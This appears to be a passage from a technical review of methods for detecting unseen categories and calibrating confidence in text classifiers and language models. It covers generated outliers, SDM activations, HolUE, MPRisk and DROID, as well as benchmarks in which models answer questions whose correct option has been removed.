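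Using generated outliers worked far better than using softmax confidence in every row, but on the chatbot exchanges the detector still accepted more than half of the unfamiliar texts. In the fourth row, accuracy on known texts fell from 83.5% to 68.9%. Accuracy also fell with real outliers, to 73.5%, so some of the loss comes from the similarity of the categories rather than the generated text. A smaller generator, with eight billion parameters, did only moderately worse. With it, the detector accepted 13.6% of the film reviews and 18.8% of the statements about minority groups.

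The prompts describe the test data. For example, the prompt for mathematics problems specifies the marker that precedes the final answer in the test dataset. The results are therefore more comparable to those of CoNAL with the true category name than to those of standard CoNAL, which deletes that name. In a stricter experiment, a detector trained on generated mathematics problems and statements about minority groups rejected programming problems almost perfectly, although it had seen none in training. But programming problems are easy to reject because they are very unlike news comments.

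Many of the unfamiliar texts have a correct answer among the known categories. A statement about a minority group can be toxic or harmless, just like a news comment. Among the statements that the detector failed to mark as neutral, it classified 86 as toxic, and 77 of those were. It classified 59 as non-toxic, and 34 of those were. Low confidence isn't always appropriate for such texts, because they fit the known categories despite their new style.

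Abbas and colleagues also tested selective classification with a smaller version of Llama 2, using the probability of "neutral" to decide which inputs to drop. They measured the area under the curve of error rate against coverage, where lower is better. For news comments, this method did better than softmax confidence, scoring 0.092 against 0.133 when paired with film reviews and 0.119 against 0.170 when paired with statements about minority groups. For chatbot exchanges, softmax confidence did better, scoring 0.167 against 0.173 when paired with sexual content, drugs and weapons, and 0.143 against 0.155 when paired with discrimination and hate speech.

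In the test with sexual content, drugs and weapons, dropping a fifth of the inputs removed 44% of the outliers under the new method and 27% under softmax confidence. Softmax confidence still led to fewer errors because it also removed inputs from known categories that the classifier had labeled with low confidence. Abbas and colleagues call those removals mistaken, although they are useful whenever the classifier would have been wrong. The probability of "neutral" measures only whether a text looks unfamiliar, so a system that has to abstain both on unfamiliar texts and on low-confidence predictions would need to combine the two scores.

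## Confidence scores that use distance from known examples

Training on outliers makes a classifier less confident about text that resembles those outliers. Another approach changes how the classifier computes confidence, without generating outliers, so that an input far from every known example can't get a high value. Softmax can give such an input a high value because it uses only the differences between the classifier's scores.

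### From softmax to the SDM activation

*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2026) proposes a replacement for softmax called the SDM activation. The language model's weights stay fixed. A small added network, the adaptor, turns the model's internal representation of a text into a vector, then uses that vector to compute one score for each category. The method stores the vector and the adaptor's prediction for every training text.

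For a new text, the method sorts the training texts by the distance of their vectors from the new text's vector. Starting with the nearest, it counts texts until it reaches one that the adaptor misclassified or whose category differs from the adaptor's prediction for the new text. This count is the similarity $q$. If the prediction is "football" and the 30 nearest texts are correctly classified football reports but the next is about tennis, $q$ is 30.

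The method computes the distance term $d$ using a calibration set of labelled texts held out from training. For each category, it finds the share of calibration texts that are further from their nearest training text than the new text is from its own, and $d$ is the lowest of these shares. If the new text is further from its nearest training text than every calibration text is, $d = 0$.

The adaptor's scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ supply the magnitude, as in softmax. The three quantities combine as

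$$\text{SDM}(z)_i = \frac{(2+q)^{\,d z_i}}{\sum_{c=1}^{K} (2+q)^{\,d z_c}}$$

The formula is softmax with a temperature of $1/(d \ln(2+q))$, which becomes ordinary softmax when $q = e - 2$ and $d = 1$. Each input has its own temperature, which rises as the input moves away from the known examples, whereas temperature scaling uses one temperature for all inputs.

Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize texts about football, tennis and cycling, and it gives each of four texts a score of 4 for football and 0 for the other two sports. Softmax converts these scores to a confidence of 0.96 in "football" for all four texts. The values of $q$ and $d$ below are invented.

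| Text | $q$ | $d$ | Softmax confidence | SDM confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A football report | 100 | 0.6 | 0.96 | Above 0.999 |
| An article on a footballer who took up tennis | 0 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| A recipe | 0 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| A rugby report that lies among the football reports | 80 | 0.5 | 0.96 | Above 0.999 |

The recipe's confidence score falls almost to the minimum of 1/3. But the rugby report, which also belongs to an unseen category, gets an even higher score than it does under softmax.

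Schmaltz adds a stricter rule for accepting answers, the SDM estimator, which requires a high $q$ as well as high confidence. The rule first replaces $q$ with $(2+q)$ raised to the power of the confidence, if that is smaller. It then searches the calibration set for a cut-off on this adjusted value above which at least 95% of the texts in each category have a probability of 0.95 or more for their own category. In one experiment on film reviews the cut-off was 52.2, which the football and rugby reports would pass. If no cut-off meets the condition, the rule rejects every answer, which Schmaltz takes as a sign that the model is too weak or there is too little data.

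### Tweets, generated statements and shuffled words

Schmaltz tested the rule on two language models, Phi-3.5 with 3.8 billion parameters and Mixtral 8x7B with 47 billion. One task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Training and calibration used 18,000 reviews, and the tests used another 1,583 reviews and 4,750 tweets. The other task was to classify statements as true or false. Training and calibration used 6,000 statements generated from templates. A language model wrote the 245 test statements, and people labelled them.

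The comparison includes conformal prediction and a Bayesian last layer. Conformal prediction returns a set of plausible categories, which counts as an answer here only if it has one member. A Bayesian last layer treats the final layer's weights as uncertain. The table gives the results for Phi-3.5 with a target accuracy of 95%. All figures are percentages, and accuracy covers only the accepted texts.

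| Method | Film reviews: accuracy | Accepted | Tweets: accuracy | Accepted | Statements: accuracy | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no adaptor | 93 | 98 | 78 | 96 | 84 | 97 |
| Temperature scaling, no adaptor | 95 | 90 | 84 | 79 | 88 | 76 |
| Softmax on an adaptor | 99 | 84 | 85 | 9 | 87 | 41 |
| Conformal prediction on an adaptor | 98 | 90 | 68 | 32 | 79 | 52 |
| Bayesian last layer | 99 | 82 | 94 | 7 | 88 | 38 |
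| SDM estimator | 99 | 68 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 12 |

Only the SDM estimator reached the target on the tweets and the statements, but on very few texts. The 12% of statements amounts to about 29, all of which it labelled "true". A classifier with a real accuracy of 90% would get all 29 right about one time in twenty, so the result doesn't establish 95% accuracy.

The rule also rejected nearly all the correct answers. The adaptor trained with the SDM formula classified 88% of the tweets correctly, or more than 4,000, but the rule accepted only about 50. Ordinary softmax on the same adaptor, with a threshold of 0.95, accepted 87% of the tweets with 91% accuracy. That would be far more useful to someone who could tolerate 9% errors, although they would need labelled tweets to know the accuracy.

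Most of the reduction in confidence comes from the distance term $d$. For a typical known text, $d$ is at most about 0.5, because half the calibration texts are closer to the training data than the median. When Schmaltz used $d$ without $q$, the classifier reached 0.95 confidence on 54% of film reviews, compared with 81% under the full formula. On tweets, the shares were below 1% and 2%, respectively.

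With Mixtral, the rule accepted 2% of the tweets with 95% accuracy, while the Bayesian last layer accepted 12% with 96% accuracy. Schmaltz also requires a method to reach the target accuracy within each category and each predicted label. The Bayesian method did not, because its accuracy was 79% among the tweets it labelled negative. On the statements, the SDM search found no cut-off for Mixtral that met the 95% target, so it rejected them all. With a 94% target, it accepted 19% of the statements with 96% accuracy.

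Schmaltz prefers rejection to an unexpected drop in accuracy, but acknowledges that a method that rejects everything would meet the reliability condition. A method that meets the condition is better if it rejects fewer texts. If a method often rejects even familiar text, the suggested remedies are more or better data, a stronger model or a lower target. A system can also pass rejected texts to a person or a more expensive model, which is practical when it rejects a third of film reviews but hardly practical when it rejects 99% of tweets.

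The tweets and statements test a change of style rather than a new category, since every text belongs to a known category. A further test, the closest to an unseen category, puts the words of each statement in random order. The result is arguably neither true nor false, although Schmaltz counts "false" as correct. Softmax on Phi-3.5 without an adaptor accepted 99% of the shuffled statements, and the SDM estimator accepted none. This is good evidence that the SDM estimator rejects text far from its training data, but text from a real unseen category would consist of ordinary sentences.

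### Distance from category centres

Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, do test unseen categories. Their system uses BERT and a small trained network to turn each text into a vector $z$ of length 1, and represents each known category by a central vector $\mu_c$. It scores a text by its similarity to the closest centre:

$$s(x) = \max_{c} \; \mu_c^\top z$$

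If the score reaches a threshold $\tau$, the system assigns the text to that category. Otherwise it rejects the text as unknown. It can therefore err by accepting a text from an unseen category, rejecting a text from a known category, or choosing the wrong known category.

Erlygin and Zaytsev keep these decisions fixed and estimate which are likely to be wrong. They adapt HolUE, a face recognition method that combines two sources of uncertainty. The first is the text's position, since the decision could easily have been different for a text between two centres or near the rejection threshold. The second is the text's own ambiguity, which the network estimates by predicting how widely the text's vector could vary. Vague or oddly phrased texts should get a wide spread. A second, small network, trained on the system's errors on validation data, merges the two into one score.

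The intent test uses CLINC150, a collection of requests to a conversational assistant, with 150 known intents and a set of requests that match none of them. The topic tests use questions from Yahoo, news stories from AG News and encyclopedia articles from DBPedia, with some topics held out. In the authorship test, the system has three documents from each of 100 known authors and must reject documents by 100 others.

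The prediction rejection ratio measures how fast $F_1$ improves as the system discards its most uncertain decisions, up to half of them. A perfect ordering of errors gives 1, a random ordering gives 0, and a negative value means the ordering is worse than random. The table gives results with $\tau$ set so that the system accepts 10% of unseen texts.

| Task | Distance from the threshold | Spread only | Position only | HolUE |
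|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo questions | −0.18 | 0.17 | −0.18 | 0.79 |
| AG News stories | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.52 |
| DBPedia articles | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| CLINC150 intents | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Authorship | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.36 |

HolUE leads on every task here, with a wide margin on Yahoo questions. The lead is smaller when the system accepts more unseen texts. At 50% acceptance, HolUE scored 0.51 on authorship and position alone scored 0.47. On AG News at 20%, HolUE scored 0.41 and two simpler methods scored 0.42, although Erlygin and Zaytsev write that HolUE wins at every setting. The gains of 40% to 365% that they highlight are relative to the spread-only method, which is often the weakest. HolUE also learns from labelled errors and the other three methods do not, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from combining the two sources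 of doubt.

### The expected share of unseen inputs

At a fixed threshold, the error rate among accepted answers rises with the share of inputs that come from unseen categories. Suppose a system accepts 10% of texts from unseen categories and 80% of texts from known ones, and classifies all the accepted known texts correctly. If 100 of 1,000 texts are from unseen categories, it accepts 10 of those and 720 known ones, so 1.4% of its accepted answers are wrong. If 900 are from unseen categories, it accepts 90 of those and 80 known ones, so 53% are wrong.

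Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, build this share into their estimate of risk. Let $\beta$ be the probability, before reading a text, that its category is unseen. Let $k$ be the density of known texts at the text's position, averaged over the known categories, and $u$ the density of unseen ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the text is unseen:

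$$P_0 = \frac{\beta u}{\beta u + (1 - \beta)\, k}$$

Suppose known texts are three times as dense as unseen ones at some position. With $\beta = 0.5$, $P_0$ is 0.25, so accepting the text is the safer choice if both kinds of mistake cost the same. With $\beta = 0.9$, $P_0$ is 0.75 and rejecting it is safer. The decision changes at $\beta = 0.75$, although the text and the classifier are the same. (The example ignores the risk of choosing the wrong known category.)

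The new method, MPRisk, also leaves the system's decisions fixed and ranks them by risk. For an accepted text, the risk is $P_0$ plus the probabilities of all known categories except the chosen one. For a rejected text, it is $1 - P_0$. MPRisk adds a penalty for rejected texts with a widely spread vector, because these may be garbled texts from known categories. It combines these parts using four weights tuned on validation data.

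The share $\beta$ also affects this ranking. With $\beta = 0.5$, an accepted text with $k = 3u$ has a risk of 25% and a rejected one with $k = 0.2u$ has a risk of 17%, so a person with time to check only one should check the accepted text. With $\beta = 0.1$, the risks are 4% and 64%, so the person should check the rejected text instead.

HolUE instead measures how far the evidence has moved the probabilities from their starting values, which can rank a less reliable guess above a more reliable one. If three categories start out equally likely, final probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have moved further than 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, even though the best guess is wrong 50% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second. HolUE's additional network has to learn to correct for this.

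Erlygin and colleagues reran HolUE for comparison. The table again uses the setting where the system accepts 10% of unseen texts. The last column shows the ECE, in percentage points, after a further step converts MPRisk's scores into error probabilities.

| Task | HolUE, April | HolUE, September rerun | MPRisk | ECE of MPRisk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo questions | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 22.8 |
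| AG News stories | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.54 | Not given |
| DBPedia articles | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 41.6 |
| CLINC150 intents | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 25.4 |
| Authorship | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 19.2 |

MPRisk beat the rerun of HolUE on four tasks, but the gain was statistically clear only on DBPedia and, barely, on CLINC150. HolUE's original score on DBPedia was higher than MPRisk's. Erlygin and colleagues describe their setup as identical to the earlier one, so HolUE's drop from 0.85 to 0.52 is unexplained, and the evidence for MPRisk on text is weak. On images and audio, MPRisk had the best or equal best score at every setting.

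The experiments also don't test the effect of the expected share, because $\beta$ is 0.5 throughout. Erlygin and colleagues rely on earlier work for the claim that the results are robust to its value. With equal weights, MPRisk scored −0.15 on the Yahoo questions, so it depends heavily on tuning. They did not test what happens when the relative seriousness of the errors differs between validation and use.

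Neither method gives reliable probabilities on text. MPRisk's ECE was 2 points on one set of face images but 19 to 42 points on the four text tasks with reported figures, and HolUE's range on text was similar. A method with a good overall ranking can still detect unseen categories poorly. Nearly all the errors on Yahoo questions were rejections of known texts, so tuning favoured detecting those errors. MPRisk's AUROC for finding wrongly accepted unseen questions was 0.20, far below chance, while distance from the threshold reached 0.77.

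### Unseen categories close to known ones

Distance can reveal an unseen category only if the embedding separates it from the known ones. Training a network to distinguish football, tennis and cycling doesn't teach it to separate rugby from football, so it may place both in the same region. A rugby report in that region would be close to training examples and have many football neighbours, both of which raise its confidence in the SDM formula.

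MPRisk has the same weakness for a different reason. It assumes that unseen categories are spread evenly over all possible directions of the vector, which makes $u$ tiny compared with $k$ near a known centre. If $k$ is a million times $u$, even $\beta = 0.9$ gives a $P_0$ of only about 0.00001. Erlygin and Zaytsev expect that wrongly accepted texts will often lie near a boundary, where HolUE can flag them, but it would not flag a rugby report in the middle of the football region.

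Detecting held-out intents from the same dataset is harder than detecting text from elsewhere. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) compares several distance-based detectors on bank queries, requests to an assistant (CLINC150) and programming questions. The local outlier factor compares the density of examples around a text with the density around its neighbours. The Mahalanobis detector measures distance from the known data, adjusted for the data's spread in each direction. DA-ADB learns a boundary around each known intent. The table gives $F_1$ on unseen queries, in percent, when 25% or 75% of the intents are known.

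| Method | Bank, 25% | Bank, 75% | Assistant, 25% | Assistant, 75% | Programming, 25% | Programming, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 72.6 | 54.2 | 92.0 | 82.8 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 85.7 | 33.4 | 84.9 | 51.3 | 83.0 | 28.5 |
| DA-ADB | 86.6 | 69.4 | 93.2 | 86.0 | 92.7 | 74.6 |
| DROID | 96.6 | 91.2 | 98.6 | 92.5 | 97.2 | 90.1 |

The local outlier factor worked well on requests to an assistant but missed almost all programming questions from unseen categories. All the methods scored lower when 75% of the intents were known. This may be partly because a query with an unseen intent is then more likely to have a close known neighbour. There are also fewer unseen queries, which lowers $F_1$ for a given rate of false alarms.

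With 25% of the bank intents known, the test has 760 known queries and 3,520 unseen ones, according to the paper. A system that rejected every query would therefore have an $F_1$ of about 90% on unseen queries, higher than every method in the table except DROID, but its $F_1$ on known queries would be zero. DROID's average $F_1$ on the known bank intents was 85.0%, so its score on unseen queries does not come from rejecting everything.

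DROID, the best method in this comparison, uses a classifier with an extra category for outliers instead of a distance score. It rejects a query if its confidence in every known intent is below 0.7. To create artificial outliers, Rashwan and colleagues mix the vectors of two known intents, and they add questions from an unrelated dataset. Distance scores are meant to avoid the need for artificial outliers.

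DROID also uses better embeddings, which come from a general text encoder and a second encoder adapted to requests like those in the test. When Rashwan and colleagues replaced the adapted encoder with an unadapted one, $F_1$ on bank queries fell from 95.6% to 89.8% for unseen intents and from 90.8% to 65.6% for known ones. About a third of the unseen bank queries in the 25% test come from CLINC150, so not all of them are close to the known intents.

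Schmaltz suggests adding any examples already collected from an unseen category to the stored training texts, without retraining. The adaptor can never predict that category, so the count of matching neighbours stops at the first of these examples. A rugby report whose nearest neighbour is a stored rugby report would then have $q = 0$, and the SDM estimator would reject it. Schmaltz leaves a comparison with an explicit "other" category to future work.

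Adding these texts also reduces the distance to the nearest stored example, which can raise the confidence in the SDM formula. If the tester stores some recipes, $d$ for the recipe in the earlier table might rise from 0.02 to 0.9. With $q$ still at 0, the confidence in "football" would rise from 0.35 to 0.86. The estimator would still reject the recipe, but anyone who read the confidence directly would be more misled than before.

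## Large language models when the correct category is missing

A general language model gets its list of categories in the prompt, so a user can leave out the correct one without retraining the model. Researchers usually do this by deleting the correct option from a multiple-choice question. The model's confidence in each remaining option should then be close to zero, or to 1/K if the measure cannot go lower, where K is the number of remaining options.

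### Medical questions without the right answer

In *When Confidence Fails* (August 2026), Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues tested five models on 500 questions from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams. Each question had four options. They replaced the correct one with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", placed at random among the other three. They counted this choice as correct and any other as an unsupported answer.

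Each model gave an answer and a numerical confidence. The paper also computes the probability of the chosen option, after rescaling the four options' probabilities to sum to one, for every model except GPT-5, whose interface does not supply the necessary data. The table gives percentages.

| Model (release) | Accuracy before removal | Stated confidence before | Stated confidence after | Unsupported answers | Unsupported answers stated with over 80% confidence | Probability of chosen option after |
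|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 82.8 | 80.9 | 69.1 | 80.8 | 18.6 | Not available |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 78.4 | 90.9 | 86.3 | 61.8 | 42.8 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 70.6 | 90.1 | 87.1 | 63.2 | 42.4 | 91.3 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 75.0 | 90.8 | 97.0 | 79.8 | 82.8 | 28.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 (2024) | 49.8 | 98.7 | 99.8 | 76.2 | 76.0 | 65.7 |

Every model gave an unsupported answer to most of the questions. Stated confidence fell by 12 points for GPT-5 and by 3 to 5 points for the two GPT-4o models, and rose slightly for the other two.

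GPT-5 had the highest rate of unsupported answers, but only 93 of its 404 had a stated confidence above 80%. GPT-4o gave 309, of which 214 were above 80%. A user who ignored answers below that level would see fewer unsupported answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, but might also lose many of GPT-5's correct answers to ordinary questions.

The figures for Llama 3 contain an error. It chose "insufficient information" for 15.6% of questions and gave unsupported answers to 79.8%, which adds up to only 95.4%, and its confident unsupported answers outnumber its unsupported answers in total. This may be because some replies had no readable option and counted as wrong in one column but not the other. Some of the study's ECE figures are also impossible if they cover the same answers as its averages, because ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's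 ECE is 49.1% after removal, but its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 50.3 points. The averages are a safer guide, though they include the times a model chose "insufficient information", when high confidence would be right.

The wording of the replacement option may also have counted against the better models. A question about which drug treats a disease still contains enough information to answer it after the drug is removed from the options, so a model that can name the drug could reasonably reject "insufficient information" as false. This might help explain why GPT-5, the most accurate model on the original questions, chose that option only half as often as GPT-4o. "None of the above" would have been a fairer replacement, though some questions would still have a defensible answer among the remaining options. For example, if a question asks for the most common cause of a condition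 and that cause is removed, the next most common is the best one listed.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues also kept all the answer options and added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete. Even the strongest warning lowered average confidence by only 1 to 4 points. They consider this a failure to account for uncertainty. But the warnings removed no information, and accuracy barely changed, so a well-calibrated model should have stayed about as confident.

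### "None of the above" in questions about video

In June 2026, Wang, Lin and colleagues ran a similar test in *When No Answer Is Correct* on models that process video as well as text. They deleted the correct option and tried three prompts. The first listed "none of the above" as an option. The second left it off the list but told the model to write it if no option was correct. The third only told the model to choose an option.

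The table gives percentages for eight of the 13 models. All are from 2025 except GPT-4o. The first six rows use Video-MME, a general test of video understanding, and the last two use EgoSchema, which has long videos filmed from the camera wearer's viewpoint.

| Model | Accuracy with the right answer listed | Chose "none" from the list | Wrote "none" when told it could | Objected without a prompt |
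|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.9 | 33.9 | 43.6 | 2.4 |
| MiMo-VL 7B | 64.3 | 40.9 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.5 | 25.4 | 11.8 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.1 | 7.9 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 67.0 | 17.4 | 16.2 | 0.7 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 65.3 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 31.0 | 28.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0 | 60.6 | 52.6 | 1.4 |

The other five were Qwen2-VL from 2024 and Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni and InternVL3 from 2025. On Video-MME, they chose "none of the above" from the list for 12% to 23% of questions. When told it could write "none of the above", Qwen2.5-Omni did so for 61.7% of questions, but most of its replies degenerated into invented dialogue or repetition, so Wang and colleagues advise caution with that figure.

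Researchers compared six models' confidence before and after replacing the right answer with "none of the above". Confidence is the probability of the chosen option, rescaled so that the probabilities of the four options add up to 100%. Confidence values before and after the change overlapped heavily, and for both Gemma models most were close to 100% in both cases. "None of the above" usually had a probability near zero. These models were therefore about as confident in a wrong option as in their earlier answers, even though "none of the above" was available and correct.

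When the right answer was removed from the list, each of the nine models in this analysis was more likely to choose "none of the above" on questions it had previously answered correctly than on the others. Qwen3-VL's figures imply that it did so for about 23% of the questions it had answered correctly and 5% of the others. For MiMo-VL, the shares were about 51% and 23%. Both models therefore often failed to choose "none of the above" even on questions they had answered correctly before.

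Showing a model more frames from each video improved accuracy but made it less likely to reject a list of options that lacked the correct answer. With eight frames, Gemma 3 12B wrote "none of the above" for 24.5% of questions when told it could. With 16 different frames, the share fell to 18.4%. With the original eight frames plus eight copies of the last one, the share was 23.3%, so the extra visual content seems to matter more than the length of the input. This may be because more footage gives the model more material that appears to support a wrong option.

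Plausible wrong options also made the task harder. In questions about the order or timing of events, the wrong options were much closer in meaning to the deleted answer than in other questions. Qwen3-VL chose "none of the above" for only 9.1% and 2.3% of the questions in the two sets of this kind. Unseen categories that resemble known ones are also hard for fine-tuned classifiers to detect.

These tests don't measure false alarms. "None of the above" was the right choice whenever it was listed, so a model that always chose it would score 100%. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (September 2026) describes a design that avoids this problem by removing the right answer from only some questions, without revealing how many. This design measures how often a model answers a question whose answer is missing and how often it declines one whose answer is present.

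### Questions that nobody could answer from memory

A model may also be given a list that includes the right answer but have no way to identify it. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced ConfidenceBench, a set of 200 private multiple-choice questions, with 50 each on spatial reasoning, precise mathematics, exact words from well-known books, and "unknowable" facts. One unknowable question is about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

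The main measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome:

$$\bar{B} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the confidence and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Random guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875. The table covers all four kinds of question and averages three runs per model.

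| Model (release) | Brier score | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 0.103 | 76.0 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (2026) | 0.103 | 82.7 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning (2025) | 0.117 | 76.6 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning (2025) | 0.121 | 75.8 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini (2025) | 0.131 | 72.1 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano (2025) | 0.133 | 70.5 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning (2025) | 0.141 | 74.9 | 7.8 |
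| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 0.145 | 69.0 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 0.149 | 74.5 | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 0.183 | 70.8 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 0.191 | 67.3 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 0.213 | 69.4 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 0.227 | 60.6 | 18.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 0.251 | 57.8 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (2026) | 0.367 | 55.3 | 34.4 |

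A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105 and answered 70.5% of the questions correctly. Five of the models scored worse than random guessing at 25%, although all five were right more than half the time.

On the unknowable questions, the better models mostly stated a confidence of about 25% but were right more often than that, so they were underconfident. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by far the most overconfident model overall, was slightly underconfident on them. The models' accuracy suggests that some of these questions are easier to guess than "unknowable" implies. The volunteer answered 28% of the unknowable questions correctly.

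Models can therefore state low confidence when a question is obviously too hard for them. The prompt made this easier by defining a confidence of 25 as "guessing randomly among the 4 options". That figure is appropriate only because the correct answer is always one of the options. If the correct answer were missing, the right confidence would be zero, but the question might give no sign that it was missing.

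### An "out of scope" label

Text classification can include a "none of the above" label for inputs outside the known categories. Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025), in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, defined such a label in the prompt. They tested Mixtral 8x7B (2023), Llama 3 70B (2024) and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 (2025). For comparison, they fine-tuned BERT on ten examples per intent and rejected inputs on which the models from five training runs disagreed.

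One test used conversations between visitors and a hospital receptionist robot, with eight known intents. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 160 utterances, 27 of them out of scope.

| Model | Known utterances classified correctly (of 133) | Out-of-scope utterances rejected (of 27) | Known utterances wrongly rejected | $F_1$ on out-of-scope (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 116 | 1 | 4 | 6.3 |
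| Mixtral 8x7B | 87 | 3 | 4 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 119 | 7 | 5 | 35.9 |
| BERT | 67 | 23 | 63 | 40.7 |

The language models rarely used the out-of-scope label, even when it was correct. BERT found far more of the out-of-scope utterances, but only by also rejecting almost half of the utterances from known categories.

Mixtral rejected far more utterances when its prompt listed fewer intents. In one system, BERT passed its uncertain cases to Mixtral. With the full list of intents, the system rejected 2 of the 27 out-of-scope utterances and 1 utterance with a known intent. When the prompt listed only the intents BERT ranked most likely, the system rejected 15 out-of-scope utterances and 32 with known intents. Some of those 32 rejections may have been reasonable, because the shortened list sometimes lacked the right intent.

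A second collection consists of dialogue from television series and has 30 known intents. Llama 3 had an $F_1$ of 11.6% on its out-of-scope utterances, DeepSeek-R1 35.1%, Mixtral 38.7% and BERT 49.4%. People who had seen ten examples per intent reached 62.8%, so part of the difficulty comes from the labels.

More recent results are better, at least on CLINC150, the collection of requests to a conversational assistant. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* reports that in August 2026 Claude Haiku recognized 85.6% of the out-of-scope requests without any training examples, and lists this as an advantage over fine-tuned classifiers. Across the whole dataset, Haiku scored 88.5% and RoBERTa 89.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

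Decision models, a new kind of system, take a text and a list of categories and return a probability for each category. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) tested the September 2026 version of Jev 1.13, a decision model from TypeSafe AI. On a form of CLINC150 with 76 possible answers that included requests outside the known intents, Jev's average $F_1$ was 86.0%, compared with 83.7% for an ordinary prompted language model and 95.7% for a specially trained method. The average weights all answers equally, so if "out of scope" is one of the 76, it makes up only 1.3% of the score, and Jev could do badly on it and still reach 86%.

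They also ran three competitors from 2026 (Clef, GPT-6 Luna Decisions and Microsoft-Decision-1) on 45 of their test sets. On most of these sets, each competitor performed similarly to Jev relative to the trained method and the prompted language model.

### Confidence of zero-shot classifiers

None of those out-of-scope tests measured confidence on unseen categories. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, November 2026) compares ways to read confidence from models that classify without training examples. It covers eleven models with published weights: Qwen 2.5 7B and two sizes of Llama 3.2 (2024), three sizes of Qwen 3 (2025), and three sizes of Gemma 4 and two of Qwen 3.5 (2026).

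The table averages results over five datasets for nine of the models, excluding the two small Llama models. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not known categories from unseen ones. All figures are percentages.

| Source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 72.4 | 56.9 | 25.4 |
| Stated percentage | 72.2 | 65.8 | 21.2 |
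| Stated in words, on a five-point scale | 72.3 | 63.6 | 15.0 |
| Probability that the model calls its own answer true | 72.4 | 74.1 | 22.7 |
| Probability of the category's full name | 72.3 | 76.4 | 22.3 |
| Probability of a letter that stands for the category | 66.7 | 75.8 | 25.6 |

The models' token probabilities were much better than their stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. The five-point scale had the lowest ECE in the table, but the scale may account for some of that. It converts "very confident" to 80%, so a model that always gave this reply would overstate its accuracy by only about 8 points, even though the reply would not help identify wrong answers. Qwen 3.5 9B reached an AUROC of 79.3% and an ECE of 5.3% with a method that scores only the parts of a category's name that distinguish it from the others. Jev's figures were 80.1% and 8.6%.

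Cook and Song gave every text a correct category on the list, so they did not test unseen categories. They included CLINC150's out-of-scope requests, but "out of scope" was one of the dataset's 151 listed labels. The dataset of factual claims likewise had a "not enough info" label.

The results may not carry over to a missing category, because most of the probability-based methods rescale the category probabilities to sum to one. Like softmax, this hides cases where every category had a very low probability. A tiny total before rescaling could mean that no category fits, or that the model was about to begin its response with "Answer:" or a bullet point, as Cook and Song found some models doing.

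Asking a model whether its own answer is true compares only "true" and "false", so the probability of "true" can be close to zero for every category. This method is promising for lists that lack the right answer, although the results on videos and medical questions suggest that models might still label a plausible wrong answer true.

### Three explanations for confident wrong answers

When the correct category is missing from the list, a model may give a confident wrong answer for any of three reasons. It may fail to detect that the category is missing. It may detect this but follow the instruction to choose from the list. Or its confidence may be high only because it is measured relative to the other listed options. A few experiments distinguish between these explanations.

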